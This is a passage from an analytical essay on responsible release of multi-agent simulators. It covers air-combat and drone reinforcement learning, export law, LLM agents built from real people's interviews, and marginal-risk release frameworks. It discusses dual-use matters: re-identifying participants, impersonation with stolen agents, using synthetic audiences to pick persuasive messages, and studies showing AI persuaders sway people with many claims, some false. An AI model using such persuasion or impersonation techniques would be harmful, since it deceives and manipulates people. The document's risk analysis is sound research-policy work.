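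The training code is a bigger concern, because someone could replace the gates with other targets and repeat the training. The main stage takes less than an hour on one workstation, so anyone with the code could quickly make a new checkpoint. Withholding only the weights would therefore have achieved very little, as with the poker agent Pluribus.

The pseudocode weakens the protection, though it leaves out much of the careful engineering. The simulator reproduces the drone's low-level motor controller closely enough to predict individual motor commands with an error below 1%, and it models how the battery's voltage falls under load. A competent robotics group could rebuild all this from the paper. For an amateur it was a serious project in 2023, but it may be less so now that language models are good at long programming tasks.

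The loss to science seems moderate. Other groups can study the method and reanalyse the races, but they can't rerun the original training to check how much each part contributed.

### From JSBSim to a real F-16

Air-combat research has also moved from simulation to flight, with far more expensive aircraft. Much of it relies on JSBSim, an open-source library that calculates how an aircraft moves in three directions and rotates about three axes. The user supplies a file describing the aircraft, and JSBSim works out the forces on it from the positions of the control surfaces and the throttle.

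In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which teams' algorithms flew simulated F-16s against one another. An agent from the company Heron Systems then beat an experienced human pilot in all five simulated dogfights. *BVR Gym* (2024) notes that the competition's simulator was based on JSBSim.

AI agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme first controlled a real aircraft in early December 2022, when they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme went from simulated dogfights to actual flight in less than three years.

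The first real dogfights followed in autumn 2023, when the X-62A flew several engagements against ordinary F-16s with human pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA announced them as the first such tests in the air in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), but did not disclose who won. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned agents can manoeuvre a real fighter in a dogfight, but not that they do it better than a pilot.

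The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind research aircraft, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, fitted with a kit that connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can take over by flipping a switch. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once and to move on to combat beyond visual range. It acknowledges that hard questions remain about how well AI performs in such combat and how far people can trust it.

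JSBSim, an open flight model, was useful at the start of this work, but DARPA also had access to the aircraft, a test-pilot school and contractors who could connect the agent to the jet. The model's usefulness therefore doesn't show that publishing it gave anyone an autonomous fighter.

### An open simulator with missiles

Anyone can now download an environment closer to DARPA's next goal. Sun and Tan (2026) present *BVR Sim*, a multi-agent simulator of combat beyond visual range that uses JSBSim for its aircraft. They tested its speed with teams of up to ten. Each agent receives a table with 40 features for every aircraft and missile, then chooses how to change heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire. Simulator code picks the target and the weapon. A separate controller, tuned to the type of aircraft, moves the control surfaces and throttle to make the chosen changes.

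This division of labour makes a policy easier to move between aircraft. Sun and Tan trained one on a simulated F-16, then used it to fly other fighters without retraining. They tested it in 960 fights against a scripted opponent in each aircraft.

| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
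| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The tactics carried over fairly well, but in two of the four aircraft they were almost useless without the right controller. This is still transfer from one simulation to another, as with the CyberBattleSim agent that worked on a larger network. However, real autopilots commonly accept heading, altitude and speed commands, so the policy's outputs are closer to usable commands than "attack enemy 2" is.

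Its inputs are much less realistic. A real aircraft would have to fill in the table of opponents and missiles from its own radar and other sensors while the enemy tried to deceive them. Sun and Tan acknowledge that their radar and missile figures are simplified from public ones, and that the simulator models electronic warfare, communications, weather and countermeasures incompletely. They describe it as a research tool rather than an operational combat model.

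They present these as limitations of the research and don't discuss misuse. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University, so military use may be part of the purpose, but NeurIPS's rule on weapons research covers only papers submitted there. The simulator's GPLv3 licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, but allows use for any purpose.

Several similar environments were already public. *BVR Gym* and Light Aircraft Game both use JSBSim, while B-ACE has a simpler flight model built in a game engine. BVR Sim mainly adds speed and the ability to mix different aircraft in one battle. Its faster version simulates a fight between two aircraft at about 104 times real time. The case for releasing such tools is scientific. *BVR Gym* cites the lack of an open, high-fidelity environment for studying long-range tactics.

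### Who can get AFSIM

The US Air Force restricts access to a much broader simulator, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM). The Air Force Research Laboratory, which manages AFSIM, calls it "DoD open source" in *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022). This means that approved users within the US defence community receive the source code and can modify it, but the public can't download it.

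AFSIM is available free to US government agencies under a memorandum of understanding and to eligible defence companies under an Information Transfer Agreement, according to DSIAC (2023), a Defense Department information centre.

| | BVR Sim | AFSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Anyone | US agencies and eligible defence companies |
| Condition | GPLv3 licence | Signed agreement with the Air Force |
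| Source code | Included | Included |
| What it simulates | Combat between aircraft | Undersea, surface, land, air and space operations, with cyber and electronic warfare |
| Classified data | None | Available to some approved users |

Many people can still get AFSIM despite the restrictions. AF T3's *Information Transfer Agreement Enables AFRL Software Sharing with Industry*, an undated Air Force account, reports that 80 companies had received it. The account also says that information transfer agreements can sometimes include universities and local governments, but that AFSIM's distribution limits allowed sharing only with industry. DSIAC mentions academics in the user community, so presumably either some universities get access another way or the rules have changed.

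The Air Force controls access to AFSIM more tightly than a shared password controls access to the Diplomacy agent Cicero, because it knows which organization has signed for each copy. It also keeps the general framework separate from classified data, so a company can work with the framework without automatically getting the data. Researchers can train agents in AFSIM because it works with Python and common machine-learning tools, but secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating their experiments.

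### How US export law treats a simulator

AFSIM's managers decide whom to share it with. US export law, which has two main sets of rules, may also matter for software that academics write. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, software and technology, including civilian products with military uses.

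The Munitions List, available in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), has a broad simulation entry covering software that can model battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of listed weapons, unless another entry covers it. Read literally, this could include much academic air-combat code. A note exempts combat games that contain no controlled tactics and don't imitate the signatures of real equipment, but it is attached to the paragraph on training equipment, not the one on simulators.

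The classification often depends on what the software simulates. Richardson (2016), an export lawyer, explains in *The Real Export Compliance Challenges of Simulation Software* that a simulator of a military aircraft's cockpit falls under the Munitions List if the aircraft does. General modelling software is often EAR99, the category for items that are subject to the EAR but not on its control list. Commercial military simulators can be EAR99 too. The simulation company MAK gave VR-Forces, its program for simulating military forces, that classification in 2022, according to its *Export Control*.

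Unclassified software generally falls outside the EAR once its developers make it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", as the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also exempts software that results from fundamental research if its developers intend to publish it. However, some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, according to the eCFR.

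ITAR has its own exemption for information in the public domain, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Public domain*. The exemption includes fundamental research at accredited US universities when the results are ordinarily published and shared. A project loses that status if the university accepts restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and controls access to the results. Uploading military technical data doesn't necessarily make it exempt, and Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* warns that such data may need explicit State Department authorization.

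An author who posts a simulator publicly can rely on the exemption for published software in the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but the exemption may not apply if the author gives the simulator only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass it on. For EAR99 software the difference will often be small, but for anything more sensitive the author should ask the university's export-control office before restricting access.

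Helping users can also create legal duties. Richardson points out that a developer of uncontrolled software may provide a "defence service" by helping a foreign user set it up with controlled military data. A researcher who answers technical questions about a public simulator could in principle provide such a service without having released anything controlled.

Export law is therefore a poor substitute for a judgment about misuse. It restricts items based on what they are and who receives them, and it exempts much published research regardless of how dangerous it is. US rules also have little practical effect on a simulator that researchers in China write and post online.

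### Swarms of drones

The Munitions List also covers flight-control systems for swarms, in which drones interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to changing threats, or coordinate their targeting if armed. MARL is well suited to training such behaviour because each drone has its own partial view and has to act with the others. A lawyer would need to assess whether a trained policy, without the drone or the rest of its software, would count as part of a controlled system.

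Researchers in this area often publish their work in full. The 2025 study of drone-swarm defence mentioned earlier, for example, released even its trained checkpoints. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has public code. It uses a custom simulator in which aircraft fight in two dimensions and positions update about every tenth of a second.

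The developers say they built the simulator because they wanted full control over a lightweight platform. This explains the design but doesn't address misuse, although they could have made a good case that the risk is low. A policy trained in two dimensions doesn't learn about climbing, diving or stalling, so it is far from being able to fly an aircraft. At most, it might provide a rule for choosing manoeuvres, for use with a proper flight controller. The simulator would need to be reassessed if someone added a realistic flight model and a connection to commercial drones.

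Real swarms are also harder to fly than simulated ones, because a simulator can give every agent its teammates' positions. Real drones have to measure or transmit those positions, and both can fail. Even with only two drones in the air, Swift lost four races by colliding with an opponent it had no means of perceiving.

### What is already public and what is still scarce

Most of the components of these systems were public before the papers appeared. Swift uses a standard learning algorithm and Betaflight, an open-source program that controls a drone's motors. Its hardware is based on Agilicious, an open-source drone design. A paper on JSBSim came out in 2004. One can therefore argue that withholding another simulator or training script inconveniences researchers and hardly slows down anyone else.

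For flight models and general algorithms, the argument is convincing. It is weaker for the work needed to make them fly a particular machine:

- **Measurements from the real vehicle.** Swift needed only 50 seconds of flight, but also a motion-capture system and a drone to fly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors they measured depend on the drone, its sensors and the track, so their data would be of limited use for a different machine.
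- **Tuned controllers.** The simulated F-22 went from winning four fights in five to winning none when it had the F-16's controller settings.
- **Integration.** Several contractors worked on the kit that lets an agent fly a standard F-16, and DARPA emphasizes that they did it without changing the jet's core software.

The aircraft, flight data, controllers and engineers needed to fly a policy on real hardware are harder to obtain for fighter jets than for small drones. Only armed forces have fighter jets, and a major air force already has the rest, so BVR Sim probably gives it little that it lacks, though it might save a smaller air force some time. An individual can buy a small drone and download a working motor controller for free, which makes the training code a larger share of what is missing. The case for withholding was therefore stronger for Swift, which was built for drone racing,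 than for BVR Sim, which simulates missile combat.

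## Simulated people built from language models and personal data

In some multi-agent simulations, language models play people. The risk of releasing such a simulation comes mainly from the personal data behind the characters and from the model that plays them. The simulated world may be a cartoon town, a bargaining table or a survey form, and it is usually as harmless as the orchard in Gathering. An author who assesses only that world will therefore nearly always conclude that the release needs no safeguard.

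*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced the best-known example of simulated people, a small town with 25 inhabitants. Each starts with a fictional biography and keeps a record of everything it experiences. To decide what to do, the language model retrieves relevant memories, draws conclusions from them and makes a plan. Without these steps, the characters lose coherence within hours of simulated time, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. Publishing the characters' memories exposes no real person, because the researchers invented all the characters.

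### From invented villagers to real Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents of 1,052 real adults in the United States. (The lead author is Joon Sung Park, not the Peter Park who accused Cicero of deception.) They first published the study in 2024 and revised it in November 2026 with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5. The current procedure works like this:

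1. An AI interviewer talks with each participant for about two hours. It follows a script from an existing sociological project, with questions about childhood, family, work, politics and experiences of arrest, and makes up follow-up questions as it goes. The average participant speaks about 6,500 words.
2. The participant then answers the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, takes a personality test, plays five economic games for real money and takes part in five experiments.
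3. Two weeks later, the participant repeats everything except the interview.
4. The researchers put the interview transcript into the language model's prompt, tell the model to imitate that person, and ask it the same questions. They leave out survey questions that overlap with the interview.

The model isn't trained on the participants in this procedure, so an agent is little more than a transcript with an instruction attached.

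People don't always give the same answer twice, so the 2024 study divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

$$\text{normalized accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the agent matches}}{\text{share the person matches two weeks later}}$$

The result was 85%. *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes this as impressive. The table applies the same division to the 2026 figures for the survey.

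| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer scores 75%, so 85% is less striking than it sounds. The interview does give the model information about the individual, but mostly about their attitudes. In the economic games, none of these agents predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview captures nothing near the whole person but seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes.

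### Who can question the agents

Such an agent can leak its interview transcript if outsiders can ask it anything. A question like "Where did you grow up?" can lead the model to repeat what the participant told the interviewer. A fixed survey is much safer because the agent can only choose answers from a list.

Publishing only averages for preset groups is safer still. If users could choose the groups, they could work out how a particular person's agent answered. For example, if 60 of 100 agents answer yes to a sensitive question, and 59 of 99 do after a user removes one person, the user knows that person's agent said yes.

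The original access scheme followed this division. The project's instructions from December 2024, which survive in a copy called *genagents*, promised open access to aggregated responses on fixed tasks. Researchers who wanted individual agents' responses to open tasks would have to pass an ethical review and use a restricted API. The arrangements have since changed:

| Material | Plan in December 2024 | Access in November 2026 |
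|---|---|---|
| Code for building agents | Open | Open, including the AI interviewer |
| Aggregate results on fixed tasks | Open to researchers | Open |
| Individual answers to the fixed surveys, from people and agents | No separate tier | Academic researchers, through an access process |
| Individual agents' answers to new questions | Restricted API, after review | Not among the materials offered |
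| Interviews | Not public | Not public |

The open code originally came with over 3,000 agents that combined fictional names and addresses with demographic details from the General Social Survey. These let people try the software without exposing a participant. They are a poor substitute for the interview-based agents, since demographic details alone predict answers barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers also released one interview-based agent, which simulates a member of their team.

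Under the current, narrower scheme, academics can apply for people's survey answers with the names removed, but the data statement describes no way to ask an individual agent new questions. This limits outside scrutiny, because other researchers can check the published accuracy figures but can't test the same agents on questions of their own.

Participants can withdraw their consent, and the researchers have promised to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years. Stanford HAI also reported an audit log that lets people see what their agents are doing. Both are practical only if the agents stay on a university-controlled server, so the consent terms largely ruled out open download before anyone assessed the risk of misuse.

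### Exposure and impersonation

Park and colleagues replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but warned them that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging". Simple arithmetic shows why. If $N$ people live in a country and a share $f_j$ of them match the $j$th fact in an interview, the number who match all $k$ facts is roughly

$$N\times f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_k$$

as long as the facts are unrelated. Take 260 million American adults, and suppose that one in 1,000 has the participant's job, one in 5,000 grew up in the same town, and one in 20 has the same history of marriages and children. Only two or three people fit. A two-hour life story contains many more than three facts.

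Deleting the most sensitive sentences from a transcript wouldn't fully protect the participant, because a model can infer things the participant never said. Park and colleagues found that participants directly answered about one in ten of the scored survey questions in their interviews, but gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who never mentions their politics may still reveal them through remarks about work, church or neighbours. The researchers also warned participants during the consent process that future models might infer more than current ones, so a transcript that seems safe to publish today may not stay safe.

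A fraudster could also use a stolen agent to impersonate a participant, for example by answering personal security questions or writing to the participant's relatives with convincing details. Others could present the agent's answers as the participant's own opinions. Even the best agents in the table get more than a quarter of the survey questions wrong, and the wrong answers would look plausible because so many of the others are right.

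The access scheme protects the 1,052 participants but does little for anyone else. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, the agents still matched 67.1% of survey answers, keeping about three quarters of the improvement that the full interview gives over demographic details. Someone with a long podcast interview or a collection of private emails might therefore build a passable simulation of a person who never agreed to it. Withholding the code would hardly prevent this, because the main step is pasting text into a prompt.

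Companies are already building agents from new interviews. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of the polling company's US panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup is testing the resulting agents with Simile, a company that Park and two of the other researchers co-founded. Simile can't use the Stanford interviews because the consent terms allow only academic research. This restriction applies even to the researchers' own company, whereas secrecy about the poker agent Pluribus also suited its developers' companies.

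### Testing messages on a synthetic audience

Someone who wants to mislead voters could use simulated people as a test audience. They could write many versions of a message, show each version $m$ to $N$ agents, and keep the one with the largest average effect:

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\hat y_i(m)-\hat y_i(0)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat y_i(m)$ is how strongly agent $i$ agrees with a claim after reading the message, and $\hat y_i(0)$ is how strongly it agrees without reading the message. The only environment needed is a questionnaire. Honest users want to do the same thing, and Marlar and Ritter say one possible use of the method is to test how groups might react to something new.

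It isn't clear how well this would work. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with agents, the best-informed agents typically exaggerated the effects almost fivefold. A propagandist could still rank messages correctly if the agents exaggerated every effect equally, and the agents' effects did correlate strongly with people's (0.92). But that correlation comes from only five experiments, whose effects on people ranged from nearly zero to very large. Two drafts of an advertisement would differ much less, so agents might rank them wrongly. In the experiment with the smallest effect, which was not statistically significant among people, agents built from survey answers alone showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

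The evidence that language models can persuade real people is much stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

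The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

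The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that false arguments can persuade people too.

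Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, whereas a campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of a voter's attention.

These results concern the persuading model more than any simulated audience. Hackenburg and colleagues used general models from several companies and, for the policy discussions, told them to persuade by providing information. A propagandist could do the same without simulated people. Publishing a synthetic audience adds risk to the extent that testing messages on it would help the propagandist further, and neither study measured that.

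Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, the data needed to reproduce their results and 24 example conversations, but a UK AI Security Institute policy kept them from sharing the other transcripts. They say the policy exists because the transcripts often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasion model. In reinforcement learning terms, each conversation is an episode with a reward attached, much like RangeFactory's labelled recordings of network attacks. Removing names would address the privacy problem, but the transcripts could still be used to train a persuasion model.

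### Leaving the people out of the release

*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* has a simulator that contains no conversations at all. Its researchers collected 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but published equations in place of the raw human interactions. For each simulated situation $i$, the program draws the opponent's characteristics $H_i$, the state of the game $X_i$ and a set of chance events $U_i$. It then scores a strategy $s$:

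$$Y_i(s)=100\,F(H_i,X_i,s,U_i)$$

In bargaining, for example, $F$ gives the agent's share of the money if the two sides agree, reduced for delay. The same chance events occur for every strategy, so any difference in score comes from the strategy. A recipient can compare strategies but can't read anyone's messages or train a model to imitate them.

The substitute also reproduces only part of the research. The researchers tested whether an agent does better with information about how its opponent operates. In the simulator, this information made almost no difference to persuasion scores. In live games, where the agent could also use the information to change its message or purchase, the estimated gain was 5.9 percentile points, although the margin of error included zero. Outsiders can rerun the simulator comparison, but the simulator uses equations without language, so it can't show what a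 better message would achieve. ReBeL's public code for Liar's Dice has a similar limit.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) studied eight copies of one existing model, each given a private briefing on how to spend a public budget. The copies held 30 rounds of conversations and took a short personality test before and after. The code and data are public. There were no real people's life stories to remove, and the main experiment needed no new weights. Anyone could already run the model, so the release adds measurements of synthetic agents and very little that a malicious user would want.

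The results also matter for simulations of real people. The copies' test answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies given the same briefings but no conversations. Copies that only wrote private notes shifted at least three quarters as much, so generating text, rather than meeting others, may cause much of the change. Either way, an agent's personality can drift during a long simulation. Park and colleagues tested their agents one at a time, so their accuracy figures may not hold for an agent that has spent a month in a simulated town. Anything it said there would be even weaker evidence of what the real person thinks.

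### Is an ethics statement a safeguard?

Papers on simulated people answer the NeurIPS safeguards question differently. The study of economic games answers N/A and explains that it withholds the human records. CoffeeBench, the simulated economy with dishonest businesses, answers N/A because its fraud schemes are already well known. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) answers Yes and points to an ethics statement.

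They fine-tuned language models to stay in character as a patient, a student or a chat partner. Without such training, a simulated patient with depression may turn cheerful after a single reply. A second language model compares each reply $r_t$ with the written persona $P$ and returns $J=1$ if they are consistent and $J=0$ if not. The main score is the average over a conversation of $T$ replies:

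$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

Reinforcement learning then rewards consistent replies. This training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, so a model that had contradicted its persona in 20 of 100 replies would do so in about nine.

"Yes" is a more natural answer than "N/A" for a fine-tuned language model. The model could plausibly be misused to run romance scams or networks of fake accounts, which need characters whose stories stay consistent over many messages. The reward requires no human ratings, so someone running such a scheme could use the same method to train a new character fairly cheaply.

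An ethics statement would do little about that. NeurIPS counts usage guidelines as a possible safeguard, so a statement that sets rules for users could technically qualify, and it would have some force if a licence made the rules binding. A discussion of possible harms belongs under question 10, on societal impact, and doesn't make misuse harder, though it may show that the researchers thought about it.

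Such a statement is more useful against honest mistakes than against misuse. The consistency score measures whether a simulated patient matches a written description, not whether real patients behave that way. A developer who trains a counselling chatbot on these patients could confuse the two, and a clear warning might prevent that. The statement does not limit what a scammer can do with the files.

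## Working through a release decision

Few of the researchers who withheld something explained their reasoning in enough detail for another author to repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea of marginal risk its first full statement as a method. They wrote it for open models, but it works for a simulator too. An author takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
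2. Describe how much of this harm happens already, without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others, but open image models let non-experts make them of a specific person, often on an ordinary laptop. Defending against this seemed hard, so they judged the marginal risk considerable. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models as well, and there was no evidence of attackers succeeding with open ones.

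The second result dates from February 2024, and open models have become far better at hacking since then. It also depended on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. An author who writes down such assumptions will know when to redo the assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against the framework's steps and found six incomplete. They also acknowledge that the framework can't settle a release decision by itself. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of *not* releasing, and can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

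### Added to what?

The fourth step depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several that AI developers could use: human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. At least six AI companies had safety policies that referred to competitors' models, and some let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

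Simulation researchers do something similar when they justify a release by comparing it with the last published benchmark. Suppose ten groups publish drone simulators one after another, each slightly more realistic than the last, and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a serious misuse. Every group can truthfully say that its release adds little risk beyond the previous one, but together they have added about ten points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which nobody notices the total rising. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

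*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least say whether their baseline includes existing AI models. A simulation author could compare the simulator with the tools available today and, separately, with those available before this line of work began. If only the second comparison shows a large increase in risk, withholding one more simulator won't help much, but researchers in the field should still know how much the risk has grown.

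Tse and colleagues add a worst-case test to the comparison, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. They then sort releases into a green zone for open release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone for suspended release. They also recommend retesting after any material change, such as new tools or a different way of releasing the model. Connecting a simulator to real hardware would clearly count as a material change.

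### The Partnership on AI's publication norms

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, makes six recommendations for publishing AI research in general in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Researchers should report more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early and commend people who identify problems. Conferences should consider how well authors have engaged with the consequences, and send risky papers to a separate review by a wider range of experts. Those experts could suggest redacting part of the work, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

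Under these norms, authors should focus on the capability their own work adds and cite other papers for the general dangers. A paper on drone search needn't list everything that can go wrong with drones. Authors should also report how much computing power they used, so that readers can estimate what it would cost someone else to train a similar model.

The Partnership on AI warns conferences not to judge a paper only by the risks its authors mention, because authors would then have a reason to hide the worst ones. It also concedes that a published list of misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for criminals, and that a completed review might give people false confidence.

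An online guide from the Partnership on AI lists more specific questions. Who might want to misuse the research, and do they have the money, skill and data? How soon would another group publish the same thing? What would it cost to modify the system for a harmful purpose? Like Kapoor and colleagues, the guide has authors consider each component of a release separately.

One of the guide's examples doesn't suit simulation research. In it, code that trains a model on a single graphics processor has much less potential for misuse than code that scales to hundreds. That comparison is reasonable for large general models, but the racing drone Swift learned to fly in less than an hour on one workstation.

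### Putting the decision into numbers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If an author multiplies the two for each kind of misuse $i$ and adds up the results, the harm that an open release adds is

$$\Delta H=\sum_i\bigl(p_i^{\text{open}}-p_i^{\text{none}}\bigr)\,s_i$$

where $p_i^{\text{open}}$ is the probability of the misuse after an open release, $p_i^{\text{none}}$ is its probability without any release, and $s_i$ is its severity. A safeguard is worth using if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs:

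$$\sum_i\bigl(p_i^{\text{open}}-p_i^{\text{safeguard}}\bigr)\,s_i>V$$

Here $V$ is the research and defensive value lost because of the safeguard, including the time the authors spend running it.

The probabilities have to be absolute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage rise means far more additional deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. Likewise, if the misuse is equally severe, a release that doubles a one-in-a-million chance of it adds far less expected harm than one that raises a 10% chance to 11%.

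*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the baseline risk from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert opinion, then estimating the added risk. Simulation authors will seldom have such data, so most of their numbers will be guesses, but they can still use the calculation to see which guesses affect the result.

### A team of search drones

Suppose a university group has trained a team of drones to search rough country for missing hikers. The example, including all the numbers below, is invented.

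The release has four parts: a simulator of the drones, their heat cameras and the terrain; the training code; the checkpoints; and a bridge that turns a policy's outputs into commands for real flight controllers. Training takes a day on one workstation. Drones that can follow one person are already on sale, but the group knows of no public software that lets several real drones search together.

The group considers two threats and estimates the harm from each. A stalker might use the drones to find someone hiding in the countryside, causing $200,000 of harm. An armed group might use them to find and attack people, causing $20 million of harm. The chances in the table are the percentage points that releasing each part would add over five years if the parts above it were already public.

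| Part | Added chance of stalking | Added chance of an attack | Added harm (dollars) | Value lost by withholding (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.1 | 0.001 | 400 | 100,000 |
| Training code | 0.2 | 0.005 | 1,400 | 60,000 |
| Checkpoints | 0.5 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Bridge | 5 | 0.4 | 90,000 | 80,000 |

The group should release the simulator openly. Its estimate of the added harm would have to be 250 times too low to change that decision. The decision might be different for another simulator, for example one whose terrain was a detailed map of a real refugee camp.

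The training code should be open as well, since the group's estimate would have to be off by a factor of more than 40 to justify restricting it. Someone could adapt the code to other targets but still couldn't use the result to fly a real drone.

The decision about the checkpoints is closer, and it depends on how much time and computing power training takes. Releasing them adds little harm because anyone with the simulator and the training code can make new ones in a day. If training took months on a large cluster, withholding them would keep the skill from many more people. Releasing them might then raise the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, which would bring the added harm to $21,000, slightly more than the $20,000 lost by withholding them.

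The bridge is the only part whose added harm exceeds its value. Withholding the checkpoints instead would prevent very little harm, because someone with the bridge could train replacements. The group could also give the bridge only to identified rescue teams and researchers who sign terms of use. Suppose this prevents 70% of the harm and costs $25,000 in vetting, delay and lost research.

| Option for the bridge | Harm that remains (dollars) | Value lost (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
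|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Gated | 27,000 | 25,000 | 52,000 |
| Withheld | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The gate and full withholding both pass the test above because each prevents more harm than it causes. The gate is the better choice because it results in less total harm.

Whether the gate could prevent 70% of the harm depends on who would misuse the bridge. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. The gate would hardly affect an army, which could write its own bridge, but a stalker probably couldn't write one. However, a professional team that got hold of the bridge could package it with the checkpoints so that ordinary users only had to press a button.

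Changing some assumptions could reverse the decision on the bridge. If someone else had already published similar software, releasing the bridge would add less to the chance of an attack. If that added chance were below about 0.13 points and the stalking figure stayed the same, open release would have the lowest total. If the gate leaked so badly that it prevented less than about 39% of the harm, the group should withhold the bridge completely.

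The severity of an attack is the most contentious number. Someone who set it ten times higher would have to withhold both the bridge and the checkpoints. The group can't use the formula to decide who is right, but they can use it to see that they disagree about how bad an attack would be, not about how realistic the simulator is.

With the original numbers, the group could answer the NeurIPS safeguards question like this:

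> Yes. We release the simulator, training code and checkpoints openly, but give the bridge to real flight controllers only to identified rescue and research groups that sign terms of use. We considered that someone could use several drones to stalk or attack people, which the bridge would make much easier. Withholding the checkpoints would do little to prevent this, because anyone with the simulator and training code could reproduce them in a day.

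### What a gate costs

The group has less control over the 70% figure than over anything else in its plan, because one careless recipient can bring it close to zero. For example, the password for the Diplomacy agent Cicero ended up on a public page. Developers can put a different hidden pattern into each recipient's copy of a model's weights to trace who shared it, but making such marks survive modification is still an open problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A bridge is ordinary source code, which a recipient could rewrite.

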